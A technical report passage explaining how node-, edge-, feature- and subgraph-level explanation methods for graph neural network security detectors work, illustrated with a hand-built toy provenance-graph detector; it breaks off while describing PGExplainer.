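# Node-, edge-, feature- and subgraph-level explanations for graph neural networks, and what each answers

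## Graph detectors and what it means to explain one of their decisions

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Computers produce many graphs, such as records of which functions call each other, or of which processes start other processes and open files. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes graphs as input. It computes a list of numbers for each node, called the node's representation, by repeatedly combining the node's numbers with those of its neighbours. It then turns the representations into a label. Security teams train GNNs to flag malicious programs, vulnerable code and intrusions. A GNN trained for this purpose is called a *detector*, and its positive output is called an *alarm*.

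*Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a typical security operations centre receives more than 17,000 alerts a week, over half of them false, and that a team of ten can process about 300 a day, or roughly an eighth of the total. Analysts who have to choose among these alerts want to know what in the graph set each one off, which the alert alone doesn't show. Explanation methods score parts of the graph, which can be nodes, edges, features (the recorded attributes of a node or edge) or whole subgraphs. Scores at different levels can disagree about the same alert without any of them being wrong, because they answer different questions.

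### Three security graphs

*Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (Haque, Ali and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the code graph, a graph that represents source code, with a short C function. The function copies its input into a 100-character buffer without checking the input's length, so a long input overwrites neighbouring memory. The graph's nodes are program elements such as identifiers, literals and operators. Each edge represents one of thirteen types of relation, including `is_ast_parent` for syntax, `controls` for control dependence, and `def` and `use` for where a variable gets its value and where the code uses it. In the example function, edges connect the buffer's declaration, the copying call and the return statement that passes the buffer on. The detector gives the whole function a single label, vulnerable or not.

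Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network*, use 44 node types and 20 edge types for the same task. They report that their detector performs almost as well as large language models at a hundredth of the size. The language models in that comparison are older and smaller than those of late 2026, so the lasting part of the argument is the detector's low computing requirements. It needs 449 megabytes of graphics memory, which matters because the servers that compile and test new code have little computing power to spare.

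Control-flow graphs describe a program at the level of machine instructions. Each node is a basic block, a run of instructions with no jump in the middle, and an edge means that the second block can run directly after the first. Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, obtain these graphs by executing each sample. They encode every instruction as 438 numbers, of which 256 identify the operation and the rest cover prefixes, registers, memory offsets and constants. They then pool the instructions in each block and compress the result to 64 features with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and restore it. This makes explanations harder to interpret, because none of the 64 features has a name that an analyst would recognise. Here too the label, malware or benign, belongs to the whole graph. Other malware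 detectors use graphs of system calls or of calls to programming interfaces. Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Recent Advances in Malware Detection*, argue for all these graphs because a flat list of attributes loses the relations between them.

A provenance graph records what happened on a running computer. *GraphFaaS* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which the nodes include processes, files and sockets, and the edges are interactions such as reading a file or connecting to a remote host. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of node (process, file and network flow) and describes each by its type and a numerical encoding of text such as its file path or command line. An intrusion leaves a chain of events in the graph. In the running example from *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025), a web server process spawns a command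 shell, which then reads a password file and opens an outbound network connection.

How a graph is built determines what an explanation can identify. Yang and colleagues merge all events between the same two entities into one edge that lists the event types, which shrinks the graph considerably. But if one process both spawned another and sent data to it, a score for the merged edge cannot separate the two events. *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2026) instead represents a program's assembly flow in detail to get more granular explanations, and then needs a coarsening step because the graphs can grow large.

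### Message passing

GNNs of all these kinds share one core computation, message passing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write one round of it, a layer, as two steps:

a_v = AGGREGATE({h_u : u is a neighbour of v})

new h_v = COMBINE(h_v, a_v)

Here h_v is the representation of node v, and it starts as v's features. AGGREGATE combines the neighbours' representations into one summary, a_v. COMBINE merges a_v with v's previous representation. Both steps use the same trained weights for every node, so one model can process graphs of any size.

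After one layer, a node's representation depends on its direct neighbours, after two layers on their neighbours as well, and after k layers on everything within k steps. In a network built only from k such layers, anything more than k steps from a node cannot have influenced that node's label, so an explanation can ignore it.

The two-step formula has no explicit place for edge types. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) adds one by having each neighbour u contribute a message M(h_v, h_u, e_uv), where e_uv holds the features of the edge between u and v. The aggregation step sums these messages. The relational network in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2017) is a simple case in which each edge type r has its own weight matrix W_r, and a neighbour's contribution is based on the product W_r h_u. A file that a process read and a file that it wrote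 can then affect the process differently even if the two files have identical features. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, judges this design consistently stronger wherever the type of an edge carries much of the meaning, as it clearly does in provenance graphs.

The choice of AGGREGATE also affects which neighbourhoods the network can distinguish. Xu and colleagues show that, of three common options, a sum can preserve the number of neighbours of each kind, a mean preserves only their proportions, and a maximum ignores repetition. Suppose one process has five neighbours, two of them external addresses, and another has ten, four of them external addresses. If the other neighbours are also in the same proportions, a sum can tell the two processes apart but a mean cannot.

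For a node's label, the network applies a final function to that node's representation. For a graph's label it first needs a readout, which pools all the node representations into one:

h_G = READOUT({h_v : v is in the graph})

The vulnerability detector of Farmer and colleagues runs six layers by default and then takes the plain average over all nodes. Averaging complicates explanation because deleting any node, even one that contributed nothing, changes the divisor and so rescales the contribution of every other node.

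### What the detector labels and what the explanation scores

The *unit of prediction* is the node, edge or whole graph that receives the label. The *level of explanation* is the kind of part that receives a score, such as an edge or a feature. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two in a benchmark of eight explanation methods. Its tasks cover labels for nodes, edges and graphs, and it evaluates edge scores separately from feature scores.

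Provenance detectors differ in what they flag. Wu and colleagues list Unicorn as flagging graphs, MAGIC and FLASH as flagging nodes, and ShadeWatcher as flagging edges. The choice affects which mistakes a detector makes. When Yang and colleagues reran several systems under common conditions, the node-based MAGIC and NodLink produced more than 90,000 false positives on one dataset. Something new but harmless, such as a file whose path was absent from the training data, was often enough to cause one. Edge-based systems instead gave low scores to attack steps whose event type is common in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues also plotted MAGIC's scores against those of Orthrus, an edge-based system, and found no malicious node that scored high on both.

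Even a detector's unit of prediction can be hard to identify. Yang and colleagues class Kairos as edge-based, while Wu and colleagues class it as graph-based, and both descriptions are fair. As Dhanuka and Rastogi describe it, the network inside Kairos predicts the type of each logged event, and a large error marks the event as anomalous. The system then aggregates anomalies over 15-minute windows, links suspicious windows that involve the same entities, and raises an alarm on the whole sequence. An explanation of a Kairos alert might therefore address the score of one event or the alarm on the sequence, and the parts of the graph that matter to one may not matter to the other.

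The level of explanation is a separate choice from the output being explained. Edges can explain a graph-level alarm. Wu and colleagues, for example, use them to cut a flagged provenance graph down to a short list of events for an analyst to review. Features can explain a node's label, as when the text of a command line raises a process's score above the threshold.

| Level of explanation | What receives a score | The question |
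|---|---|---|
| Node | a process, a file, a basic block | Which entities mattered? |
| Edge | one read, one spawn, one jump between blocks | Which relations carried the evidence? |
| Feature | a file path, a node type, a keyword in a statement | Which recorded attributes mattered? |
| Subgraph | a group of nodes and edges taken as one | Which parts act together? |

The questions differ because the parts overlap. A node includes its features and every edge that touches it, so a score for a web server process mixes what the process is with everything it did. An edge score covers only one of those actions. A feature score concerns what the graph records about the process and leaves its connections in place. Subgraphs are useful for explaining decisions that depend on structure. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that in some graphs the nodes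 have no labels of their own and the connections alone determine the answer, so ranking single nodes may be meaningless.

### One decision at a time

The literature also uses the word "level" in another sense. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) separates instance-level explanations, which concern one prediction, from model-level explanations, which concern the general patterns a model has learned. *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (Chen, Amara and colleagues, 2023) defines a model-level explanation as a distinctive pattern that recurs across many graphs with the same predicted label and that receives this label itself. For a malware detector, such a pattern would show what the model treats as typical of malware. An analyst with a flagged file wants to know why that particular file raised an alarm, and a typical pattern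 may not even occur in it. Yuan and colleagues add that generated patterns may not exist in the real world. The rest of this report covers only explanations of single decisions, and "level" will always mean node, edge, feature or subgraph.

Explaining a decision also differs from describing the attack. Kairos already outputs a reconstructed attack subgraph with each alert, but Dhanuka and Rastogi built their explanation tool because that reconstruction shows what happened, not why the model found it anomalous. Nerini and colleagues point out that a model may have learned patterns that diverge from human labels, and they want explanations to match the model's behaviour when this happens. A false alarm can therefore have a correct explanation, which may well be more useful than an explanation of a correct alert because it identifies the harmless detail that triggered the detector.

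### Keeping a part and removing it

Two tests can show whether a part of the input mattered to a detector's prediction. The part is *sufficient* if the detector makes the same prediction when run on that part alone, and *necessary* if the prediction changes when only that part is removed. Chen and colleagues base their definitions on the same two tests. They define an explanation graph as a compact piece of the input that keeps the label, and a counterfactual explanation graph as one that is as close as possible to the input but gets a different label. Fidelity scores, the usual measure of explanation quality, quantify the results of these tests.

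Sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. If an alarm goes off when a program contains block A or block B, and a program contains both, each block is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the other would still trigger the alarm. If the alarm instead requires both blocks, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. A method that searches for sufficient parts and one that searches for necessary parts can therefore return different answers for the same alarm, even if both are correct.

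Wu and colleagues tested removal on a recorded attack in which a malicious browser extension launches a program that contacts the attacker's server. The alarm stayed on when they deleted two edges that represent part of the extension's interaction with a command shell, and it stayed on after two other sets of deletions. The prediction flipped to benign only when they deleted one of the shell edges together with the edge by which the extension launched the program. As a pair, those two edges are necessary to the alarm. Wu and colleagues caution that the flip describes the detector's behavior and does not prove that blocking the corresponding events on a real machine would be safe or feasible, or that it would stop the attack.

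"Removing" also needs a definition. An edge can be deleted from the graph, but a feature has to be replaced with another value because the network requires a number in that position. Nerini and colleagues take replacement values from a reference item that has a different prediction. Deletion may also produce a graph unlike any in the training data. Proszewska and Siddharth find that most of the studies they compare measure sufficiency or necessity without accounting for this.

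### The example detector

Published detectors have too many weights to follow by hand, so this report uses a much smaller one as the worked example for every level of explanation. It labels a single process, S, from a five-node provenance graph. A web server W spawned S and also piped data to it. S read a password file F and received data from two external addresses, N1 and N2. All five edges point into S. W has the feature "web-facing", F has "sensitive", and N1 and N2 each have "external". Apart from the pipe and the second address, this is close to Dhanuka and Rastogi's running example.

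The detector has one message-passing layer, which computes three counts:

- w, the number of spawn edges from web-facing nodes
- c, the number of read edges from sensitive nodes
- e, the number of receive edges from external nodes

Each edge contributes a message with one entry per count, and the aggregation step is a sum.

| Edge into S | Type | Feature of the source node | Message (w, c, e) |
|---|---|---|---|
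| from W | spawn | web-facing | (1, 0, 0) |
| from W | pipe | web-facing | (0, 0, 0) |
| from F | read | sensitive | (0, 1, 0) |
| from N1 | receive | external | (0, 0, 1) |
| from N2 | receive | external | (0, 0, 1) |
| **Sum** | | | **(1, 1, 2)** |

This is a small relational network. The weights for spawn edges pass on only the feature "web-facing", those for read edges only "sensitive", and those for receive edges only "external". The weights for pipe edges are all zero. A message therefore depends on the combination of edge type and source feature. Unlike in most working detectors, the weights were set by hand instead of learned, and the COMBINE step ignores the features of S itself. The network needs no readout because it makes predictions about individual nodes.

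The COMBINE step turns the counts into a score f, using the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero:

f = ReLU(w + c − 1) + ReLU(e) − ReLU(e − 1)

The detector raises an alarm if f is at least 1.5. With w = 1, c = 1 and e = 2,

f = ReLU(1) + ReLU(2) − ReLU(1) = 1 + 2 − 1 = 2

and S gets an alarm. Whole-number counts always give a whole-number score, so the threshold of 1.5 separates scores of 1 or less from scores of 2 or more.

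The first term needs both of its inputs. If w = 1 and c = 0, or the other way round, w + c − 1 is zero and so is the term. If both counts are zero, the sum is −1 and ReLU raises it to zero. Only w = 1 and c = 1 together give a value of 1. (A process with two spawn edges from web-facing nodes would reach 1 without reading anything, but S has only one such edge, and removing parts of the graph can only lower the counts.)

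The rest of the formula, ReLU(e) − ReLU(e − 1), is 0 with no external address and 1 − 0 = 1 with one. With two it is 2 − 1 = 1 again, so the second address doesn't change the score.

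## Node-level explanations: which entities mattered

The most direct way to score a node is to remove it, rerun the detector and record how far the output falls:

score(v) = f(graph) − f(graph without v)

The example detector gives process S a score of 2. Deleting the web server W also removes both of its edges, so w drops from 1 to 0 and f = ReLU(0) + ReLU(2) − ReLU(1) = 1. W's score is therefore 2 − 1 = 1, and its removal cancels the alarm. Deleting the password file F has the same effect through c. Deleting the address N1 leaves e = 1 and f = ReLU(1) + ReLU(1) − ReLU(0) = 2, so N1 gets a score of 0, as does N2.

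Deleting both addresses together lowers f to 1 and stops the alarm, so external traffic was essential to it even though each address scores zero. Each scores zero only because the other was still present when the detector ran again. Attackers often contact several servers or drop several copies of a file, and deleting one node at a time can make every one of them look irrelevant.

### Deleting a node and blanking it

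Blanking is a milder alternative to deletion that keeps the node and its edges but overwrites its features, often with zeros. In the example detector, both methods give the same scores because the network sums its messages and a node with all-zero features contributes an all-zero message.

The two operations come apart in networks that normalise by the number of neighbours. One is the graph convolutional network (GCN), the design behind both malware detectors described below. In the formula given by Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, a neighbour u contributes to node v with weight

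1 / √(d_u d_v)

where d is a node's number of neighbours plus one, for the node itself. Suppose v has four neighbours, so d_v = 5. Blanking one of them removes its contribution and leaves the other weights alone. Deleting it lowers d_v to 4, and the weight of every remaining neighbour grows by a factor of √(5/4), or about 12% (more if that neighbour also had an edge to the deleted node). The change in output then mixes the loss of one node's evidence with the amplification of everyone else's. A harmless node can even get a negative score, because the alarm score rises when it goes.

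Blanking and deletion also differ in networks with two or more layers. A blanked node still collects its neighbours' representations in one round and passes them on in the next, whereas deleting the node cuts those paths. A command shell that only connects a malicious script to the process under suspicion could therefore score high under deletion and low under blanking. Blanking is the better test of whether the shell's recorded details mattered, while deletion better tests whether its presence did.

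Both operations can change what the graph represents. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, contrast graphs with images, where greying out one pixel barely changes the content. Replacing one atom can turn a molecule into a different molecule or an impossible one. Similarly, deleting a block from a control-flow graph leaves a program that could not run as written.

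### Gradients and activations

Deletion needs one rerun per node, which adds up in a graph with thousands of blocks. Gradient methods score all the nodes in a single backward pass through the network. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. A node with d features has d of these rates, and a node ranking needs one number. Baldassarre and Azizpour add up the squares:

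score(v) = Σ_j (∂f/∂x_vj)²

Here x_vj is feature j of node v. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, first set the negative rates to zero and then take the length of the resulting vector:

score(v) = ‖ReLU(∂f/∂x_v)‖

The choice matters when some features lower the alarm score. Squaring discards the sign, so a node whose features lower the score can top the first ranking but scores zero in the second.

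Both formulas are versions of *saliency*, and for the example detector both agree with deletion. A small increase in W's "web-facing" feature raises f by the same amount, so W scores 1, as does F. At e = 2, a small change in e changes ReLU(e) and −ReLU(e − 1) by equal and opposite amounts, so N1 and N2 score 0. Where the output has levelled off, gradients hardly reflect what the inputs contributed, which Yuan and colleagues call the saturation problem.

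Baldassarre and Azizpour also object that a gradient measures sensitivity, which isn't the same as importance. In their toy problem, a graph represents sick and healthy people, and a sick person infects a neighbour unless the neighbour is immune or the connection is only virtual. When saliency was used to explain why person 2 became infected, it put high weight on person 2, because a person who starts out sicker ends up sicker. That is true of the network but explains the infection poorly, since it came from person 1. Max aggregation caused a separate omission in the same example. It passes on only one of several inputs, so an explanation traced backwards through it can miss other sick neighbours that would have been enough on their own to cause the infection. They suggest searching for all the inputs that would have produced a similar prediction if max aggregation had selected them.

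Integrated gradients is a partial remedy for saturation. As *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes it, the method follows a straight line from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the actual input and accumulates the gradients along the way. For feature j, with baseline b,

score_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + t(x − b)) dt

and a node's score is the sum over its features. In the example detector, the point a fraction t along the line has w = t, c = t and e = 2t. During the first half, e is below 1, so the addresses raise the score while w + c − 1 is still negative and W and F have no effect. During the second half the roles reverse. Each of the four nodes therefore gets 0.5, and the scores add up to 2, exactly the difference between f at the actual input and f at the baseline.

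The addresses now appear in the explanation, but all four nodes have the same score, so the scores don't show that the alarm needs both W and F but only one of the two addresses. The calculation also depends on how the detector responds to a "web-facing" feature at half its value, which no real provenance graph contains.

Another family of methods uses activations, the numbers that the network computes in its hidden layers. Class activation mapping (CAM) applies to networks that label whole graphs by averaging the final node representations and taking a weighted sum. If F_kn is the k-th number in node n's final representation and w_k is its weight in the alarm score, Pope and colleagues define

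score(n) = ReLU(Σ_k w_k F_kn)

Without the ReLU, the average of these scores over all nodes would equal the alarm score, so CAM gives each node's share of it. Grad-CAM extends CAM to networks with a more complicated final stage by replacing w_k with the gradient of the alarm score with respect to F_kn, averaged over the nodes. Where both methods apply, they rank the nodes identically.

After several layers, a node's final representation contains information from everything within k steps, so a block can score high because of its neighbours' instructions. Yuan and colleagues call the assumption that final representations reflect the importance of the inputs a heuristic that may not hold. They add that neither method can explain a label on a single node, so neither works for the example detector, where all the evidence ends up in the representation of S.

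### Perturbing several nodes at once

Deleting nodes one at a time missed the two addresses because it never removed both at once. *PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) removes random combinations of nodes. It only needs to run the detector, not access its weights, and it works in three steps.

1. It blanks each node with a fixed probability, runs the detector and records which nodes it blanked and whether the prediction changed significantly. (For a label on a node, it also records whether the other nodes' own labels changed.) Vu and Thai repeat this between 400 and 4,000 times, depending on the dataset.
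2. It tests pairs of variables for statistical dependence and discards nodes that appear unrelated to the prediction.
3. It fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with a table of conditional probabilities for each. The search favours the network with the highest value of log-likelihood − (log n / 2) × (number of parameters), where n is the number of samples. The second term penalises complicated diagrams.

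The example detector is small enough to test every combination. W, F, N1 and N2 can each be intact or blanked, which gives 16 cases. With zeros as the replacement values, the detector still raises the alarm in the three cases where W, F and at least one address are intact.

| Node | Drop after deletion | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Alarm survives if node intact | Alarm survives if node blanked |
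|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| N1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| N2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The addresses now matter, though less than W and F. The conditional probabilities also show the alarm's logic, which none of the other columns does. The alarm survives in 19% of all cases, 38% of those with W intact, 75% of those with W and F intact, and 100% of those with W, F and one address intact.

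But this result depends on the replacement value. Vu and Thai set blanked features to their mean over all nodes. Two of the five nodes in the example are external (S has none of the three features), so a blanked address has an "external" value of 0.4. Blanking both addresses leaves e = 0.8 and f = 1.8, still above the threshold of 1.5. The alarm then fires whenever W and F are intact, whether or not the addresses are blanked, so the dependence test would discard N1 and N2 as irrelevant.

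Vu and Thai's own results suggest that PGM-Explainer helps most when nodes act in combination. In their synthetic graphs, a node's label depends on its role in a small planted pattern, and a good explanation should return the nodes of that pattern. On the dataset where no single neighbour determines the role, PGM-Explainer scored 0.953 for accuracy. A method based on Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over all orders of adding the parts, scored 0.741, and GNNExplainer, which learns weights for edges, scored 0.612. The leading methods scored almost the same on some of the easier datasets. Scoring explanations this way assumes that the network uses the whole pattern, but Vu and Thai noticed that it sometimes needed only part of it.

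They also asked ten people to rate explanations of 48 correctly classified digit images that had been converted to graphs, and PGM-Explainer got the highest ratings. This is evidence that the explanations look sensible to people, but a detector's real reasons may not look sensible. Yuan and colleagues' main criticism is that the method leaves out edges.

### Ranking blocks of malware code

Node scores suit control-flow graphs because each node is a piece of code that an analyst can open and read. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Cyber Malware* compared methods on such graphs in 2022 and found that gradient-based methods required less computation than perturbation-based ones and did better on fidelity and sparsity (how small the explanation is).

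The same year, Herath, Wakodikar and colleagues (2022) presented *CFGExplainer*, which they believed to be the first explainer made specifically for GNN malware classifiers. Their classifier is a three-layer GCN that sorts programs into eleven malware families and a benign class, with 98% accuracy. The graphs have up to 7,352 blocks. Twelve numbers describe each block, mostly counts of instructions by type, such as calls, comparisons and arithmetic.

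CFGExplainer adds two small networks to the trained classifier. The first takes a block's final representation and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The second takes all the representations, each multiplied by its block's score, and predicts the classifier's label. Training the two together raises the scores of blocks that help predict that label, so nobody has to mark important blocks by hand. To rank the blocks of one program, the method scores them all, prunes the lowest-scoring tenth, recomputes the representations and repeats. The blocks pruned last rank highest.

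Herath and colleagues then ran the original classifier on only the top-ranked part of each graph:

| Explainer | Accuracy with top 10% of blocks | Accuracy with top 20% | Minutes per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFGExplainer | 52% | 71% | 3.9 |
| PGExplainer | 19% | 34% | 6.4 |
| SubgraphX | 16% | 20% | 127.8 |
| GNNExplainer | 11% | 17% | 42.8 |

The three competitors are general-purpose methods that score edges or search for subgraphs. Guessing among twelve equally common classes would give 8% accuracy, so GNNExplainer's smaller selections were nearly useless here. CFGExplainer's results varied by family. With a fifth of the blocks, its accuracy was 96% for Swizzor and 45% for Sdbot. CFGExplainer's speed figure excludes about two hours of initial training, which PGExplainer also needs.

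These figures measure sufficiency but not necessity, and Herath and colleagues left fuller fidelity tests to later work. Keeping only the top blocks also does not fully remove the others. The published algorithm prunes a block by zeroing its row and column in the adjacency matrix, the table that records which blocks connect. The block loses its edges but keeps its twelve features, including its original number of connections. Because a GCN includes each node in its own update, an isolated block can still produce a non-zero representation.

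Herath and colleagues manually read the top-ranked 20% of blocks in 11 to 15 samples from each family. They found instructions that scramble data with XOR, filler instructions that do nothing, and code that alters a function's return value straight after the call. Analysts would recognise all three as common in malware. But they describe only the top-ranked blocks, and without a comparison with low-ranked ones, it is hard to know whether these patterns are more common in the top-ranked blocks or occur throughout the samples.

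### From blocks to single instructions

A block may contain dozens of instructions, and its score covers them all. Higgins and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that no explainer can separate the instructions afterwards, because their block features are the sum of the encodings of the instructions inside, and a sum cannot be traced back to its parts. They therefore use an assembly flow graph, which replaces each block with a chain of nodes, one per instruction. Edges that entered the block now enter the first instruction, and edges that left it now leave the last.

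In the first stage, the method merges neighbouring blocks to shrink the control-flow graph, trains a GCN on the result, and uses integrated gradients to select a part containing about 10% of the nodes. In the second, it expands that part into instructions, trains another GCN on the expanded parts, and explains that GCN's predictions. The explainer scores edges in both stages, so the instructions at the ends of high-scoring edges stand out.

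In the setting that Higgins and colleagues rate best for explanations, removing the selected part at the block stage changed 67.5% of the correct predictions, and keeping only that part changed 8.3%, so the selection was often necessary and nearly always sufficient. At the instruction stage, removing the selection changed just 3.0% of predictions, and keeping only the selection changed 4.2%.

Higgins and colleagues count this drop in the method's favour. They reason that a part already chosen for its importance should be hard to narrow down further, and their main score subtracts the instruction-stage result from the block-stage one. But an explainer that picked instructions at random could also do badly at the second stage and so get a high score. A more cautious reading is that the evidence at this level is redundant, as it is with N1 and N2. Many instructions support the prediction, and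 the detector can do without any small group of them. The finer graph shows an analyst exactly which instruction an explanation selects, but it is much less certain that the detector relied on that instruction.

Malicious programs were also harder to explain than benign ones. On a scale that combines necessity and sufficiency, where 1 is best, block-level explanations without merging scored 0.805 for benign programs and 0.587 for malware. The origin of the data is also a concern, because all the benign programs came from one public collection and all the malicious ones from another. Shokouhinejad and colleagues warn in their malware survey that detectors can learn to recognise a file's source, for example by separating operating-system files from all others. If that happened here, an accurate explanation would highlight instructions typical of a collection.

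### What a node ranking leaves open

A node ranking is most useful for deciding where to look first, though it doesn't show why the detector raised the alarm. An analyst with the deletion scores for the example detector would start with W and F, and an analyst with a program of 7,000 blocks could start with a few hundred.

W's score, for instance, does not show which of its two relations with S mattered. Suppose the detector's weights were swapped, so that pipe edges passed on "web-facing" and spawn edges passed on nothing. Every node score in the table above would stay the same, but the alarm would now depend on the pipe instead of the spawn, and an analyst who assumed that the spawn was responsible would be wrong.

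A node score also doesn't show which of the node's attributes mattered. CFGExplainer gives each block a single score covering all twelve of its features, so a block that ranks high for its arithmetic instructions looks the same as one that ranks high for its calls.

The scores also can't be added up. Deleting either W or F lowers the example detector's output by 1, but so does deleting both. Deleting the addresses one at a time doesn't change the output, but deleting them together lowers it by 1. Real malware has such combinations too. In samples of the password stealer Ldpinch, Herath and colleagues found one thread that reads data from a pipe and sends it over the network, and another that receives data and writes it to a pipe. Harmless programs perform each of these operations, and an analyst given only a ranked list of blocks has to work out how they fit together.

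## Edge-level explanations: which relations carried the evidence

In the example detector, the web server W got one node score for two relations with process S, because it both spawned S and piped data to it. Scoring edges separates the two. The simplest method is again deletion:

score(edge) = f(graph) − f(graph without the edge)

Deleting the spawn edge lowers w from 1 to 0 and f from 2 to 1, so the spawn edge scores 1. Deleting the pipe edge changes nothing, so it scores 0. The read edge from the password file also scores 1. Each receive edge scores 0 because, when it is deleted, the other still supplies an external address. If the pipe edge rather than the spawn edge carried the evidence, their scores would swap.

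Gradients give the same values. To compute them, we multiply each edge's message by a weight m, which equals 1 in the original graph. The edge's gradient is the rate at which f changes with m. This rate is 1 for the spawn and read edges. It is 0 for the pipe because the pipe's message is all zeros. The receive edges also get 0, for the same reason that the addresses had zero saliency.

The five scores add up to the detector's own score of 2. This is a coincidence, because deleting edges one at a time misses their joint effects, just as deleting nodes one at a time does. A method has to vary several edges at once to capture these effects.

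### GNNExplainer's edge mask

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small subgraph G_S that accounts for the prediction Y. They state the goal as maximising mutual information:

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The detector is already trained, so H(Y) is constant, and the task is to minimise the uncertainty of the detector's prediction when it runs on G_S alone. But a 99% prediction of "benign" has the same entropy as a 99% prediction of "malicious", so a subgraph that reverses the label could score as well as one that keeps it. In practice, Ying and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the label y and minimising −log P(y | G_S).

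Trying every subgraph is impossible for all but the smallest graphs, since even 100 edges have more than 10^30 subsets. Ying and colleagues therefore let an edge be partly present by giving it a mask value m = σ(θ), where the sigmoid function σ maps any number θ to a value between 0 and 1. They interpret m as the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation, and they run the detector once on the average graph instead of averaging over many random subgraphs. The mathematical argument for this shortcut assumes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this is false for neural networks and rely on good results in experiments.

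A mask of all ones would keep the prediction and explain nothing, so the loss needs two penalties:

L = −log P(y | masked graph) + α Σ m + β H(m)

H(m) = −(1/|E|) Σ [m log m + (1 − m) log(1 − m)]

The sums run over all edges, |E| is the number of edges, and α and β set the strength of the penalties. The size penalty α Σ m increases with each mask value, so it favours keeping fewer edges. The entropy penalty β H(m) is largest when all mask values are 0.5 and zero when they are all 0 or 1, so it pushes each value towards 0 or 1.

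The method then runs a loop:

1. Start with random values of θ, which typically puts the masks around 0.5.
2. Multiply each edge by its mask value and run the detector on the result.
3. Compute L and its gradient with respect to every θ.
4. Move each θ a small step in the direction that lowers L, and leave the detector's own weights alone.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then discard edges with low mask values.

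Ying and colleagues use 100 to 300 repetitions and a size weight of 0.005. They can also learn a mask over features in the same loop. To extract the final subgraph, they choose the highest threshold that leaves a subgraph of a preset size. In their synthetic tests, that size is the true size of the planted pattern, which an analyst with a real alert doesn't know.

The table shows what the loss rewards in the example detector.

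| Mask (spawn, read, pipe, N1, N2) | Score f | Sum of masks | Entropy H(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.28 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Halving both receive edges gives e = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and leaves f at 2. Any other split that adds up to 1 gives the same result and the same size penalty, so without the entropy penalty the mask can spread its weight over the two addresses in any proportion. The entropy penalty makes the mask keep one address and drop the other, and which one it keeps depends on the random starting values.

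The starting values can do more damage to the other two edges. Suppose the masks for the spawn and the read start at 0.45 and 0.5. Then w + c − 1 is −0.05, ReLU turns it into zero, and a small change to either mask has no effect on f. Only the penalties still act on the masks, pushing both towards zero, so the loop discards the two edges with the highest deletion scores. If the masks had started at 0.55 and 0.5, their sum would have exceeded 1 and both would have grown. Real detectors have many more paths for the gradient, but they also have many ReLU units that can block it.

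### Half an edge

A process either received data from an address or didn't, so an edge mask of 0.5 doesn't correspond to anything a log can contain. Yuan and colleagues call this the "introduced evidence" problem, where any mask value other than 0 or 1 may add new meaning or noise to the input. In the example detector, masks of 0.75 on the spawn and read edges, with one receive edge intact, give f = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. This score is exactly enough to trigger an alarm, but no real set of edges produces it.

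Longa and colleagues distinguish soft masks, which allow any value from 0 to 1, from hard masks, which allow only 0 and 1. A threshold turns a soft mask into a hard one, but the detector can respond differently to the two. With both receive edges at 0.5, the detector still raises the alarm. A threshold of 0.6 removes both edges, and f falls to 1. The analyst then sees only the remaining subgraph, which does not trigger the alarm.

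Adding whole edges one at a time avoids the artificial values that fractional edges introduce. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, Causal Screening repeatedly adds whichever edge brings the prediction closest to the original. But it can get stuck. On the example detector, starting from an empty graph, the best first choice is either receive edge, which raises f from 0 to 1. After that, no single addition helps, because the spawn and the read raise the score only as a pair.

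### PGExplainer: one network for all inputs

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for each alert. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train a second network, PGExplainer, that predicts the mask for any graph. For a graph-level label, it scores the edge between nodes i and j as

ω_ij = MLP([z_i ; z_j])

where z_i and z_j are the detector's final representations of the two nodes and MLP is a small neural network. To explain a label on a node v, the input also includes z_v, since an edge can matter to one node's label and not to another's. Training uses nearly the same loss as GNNExplainer, summed over many examples.

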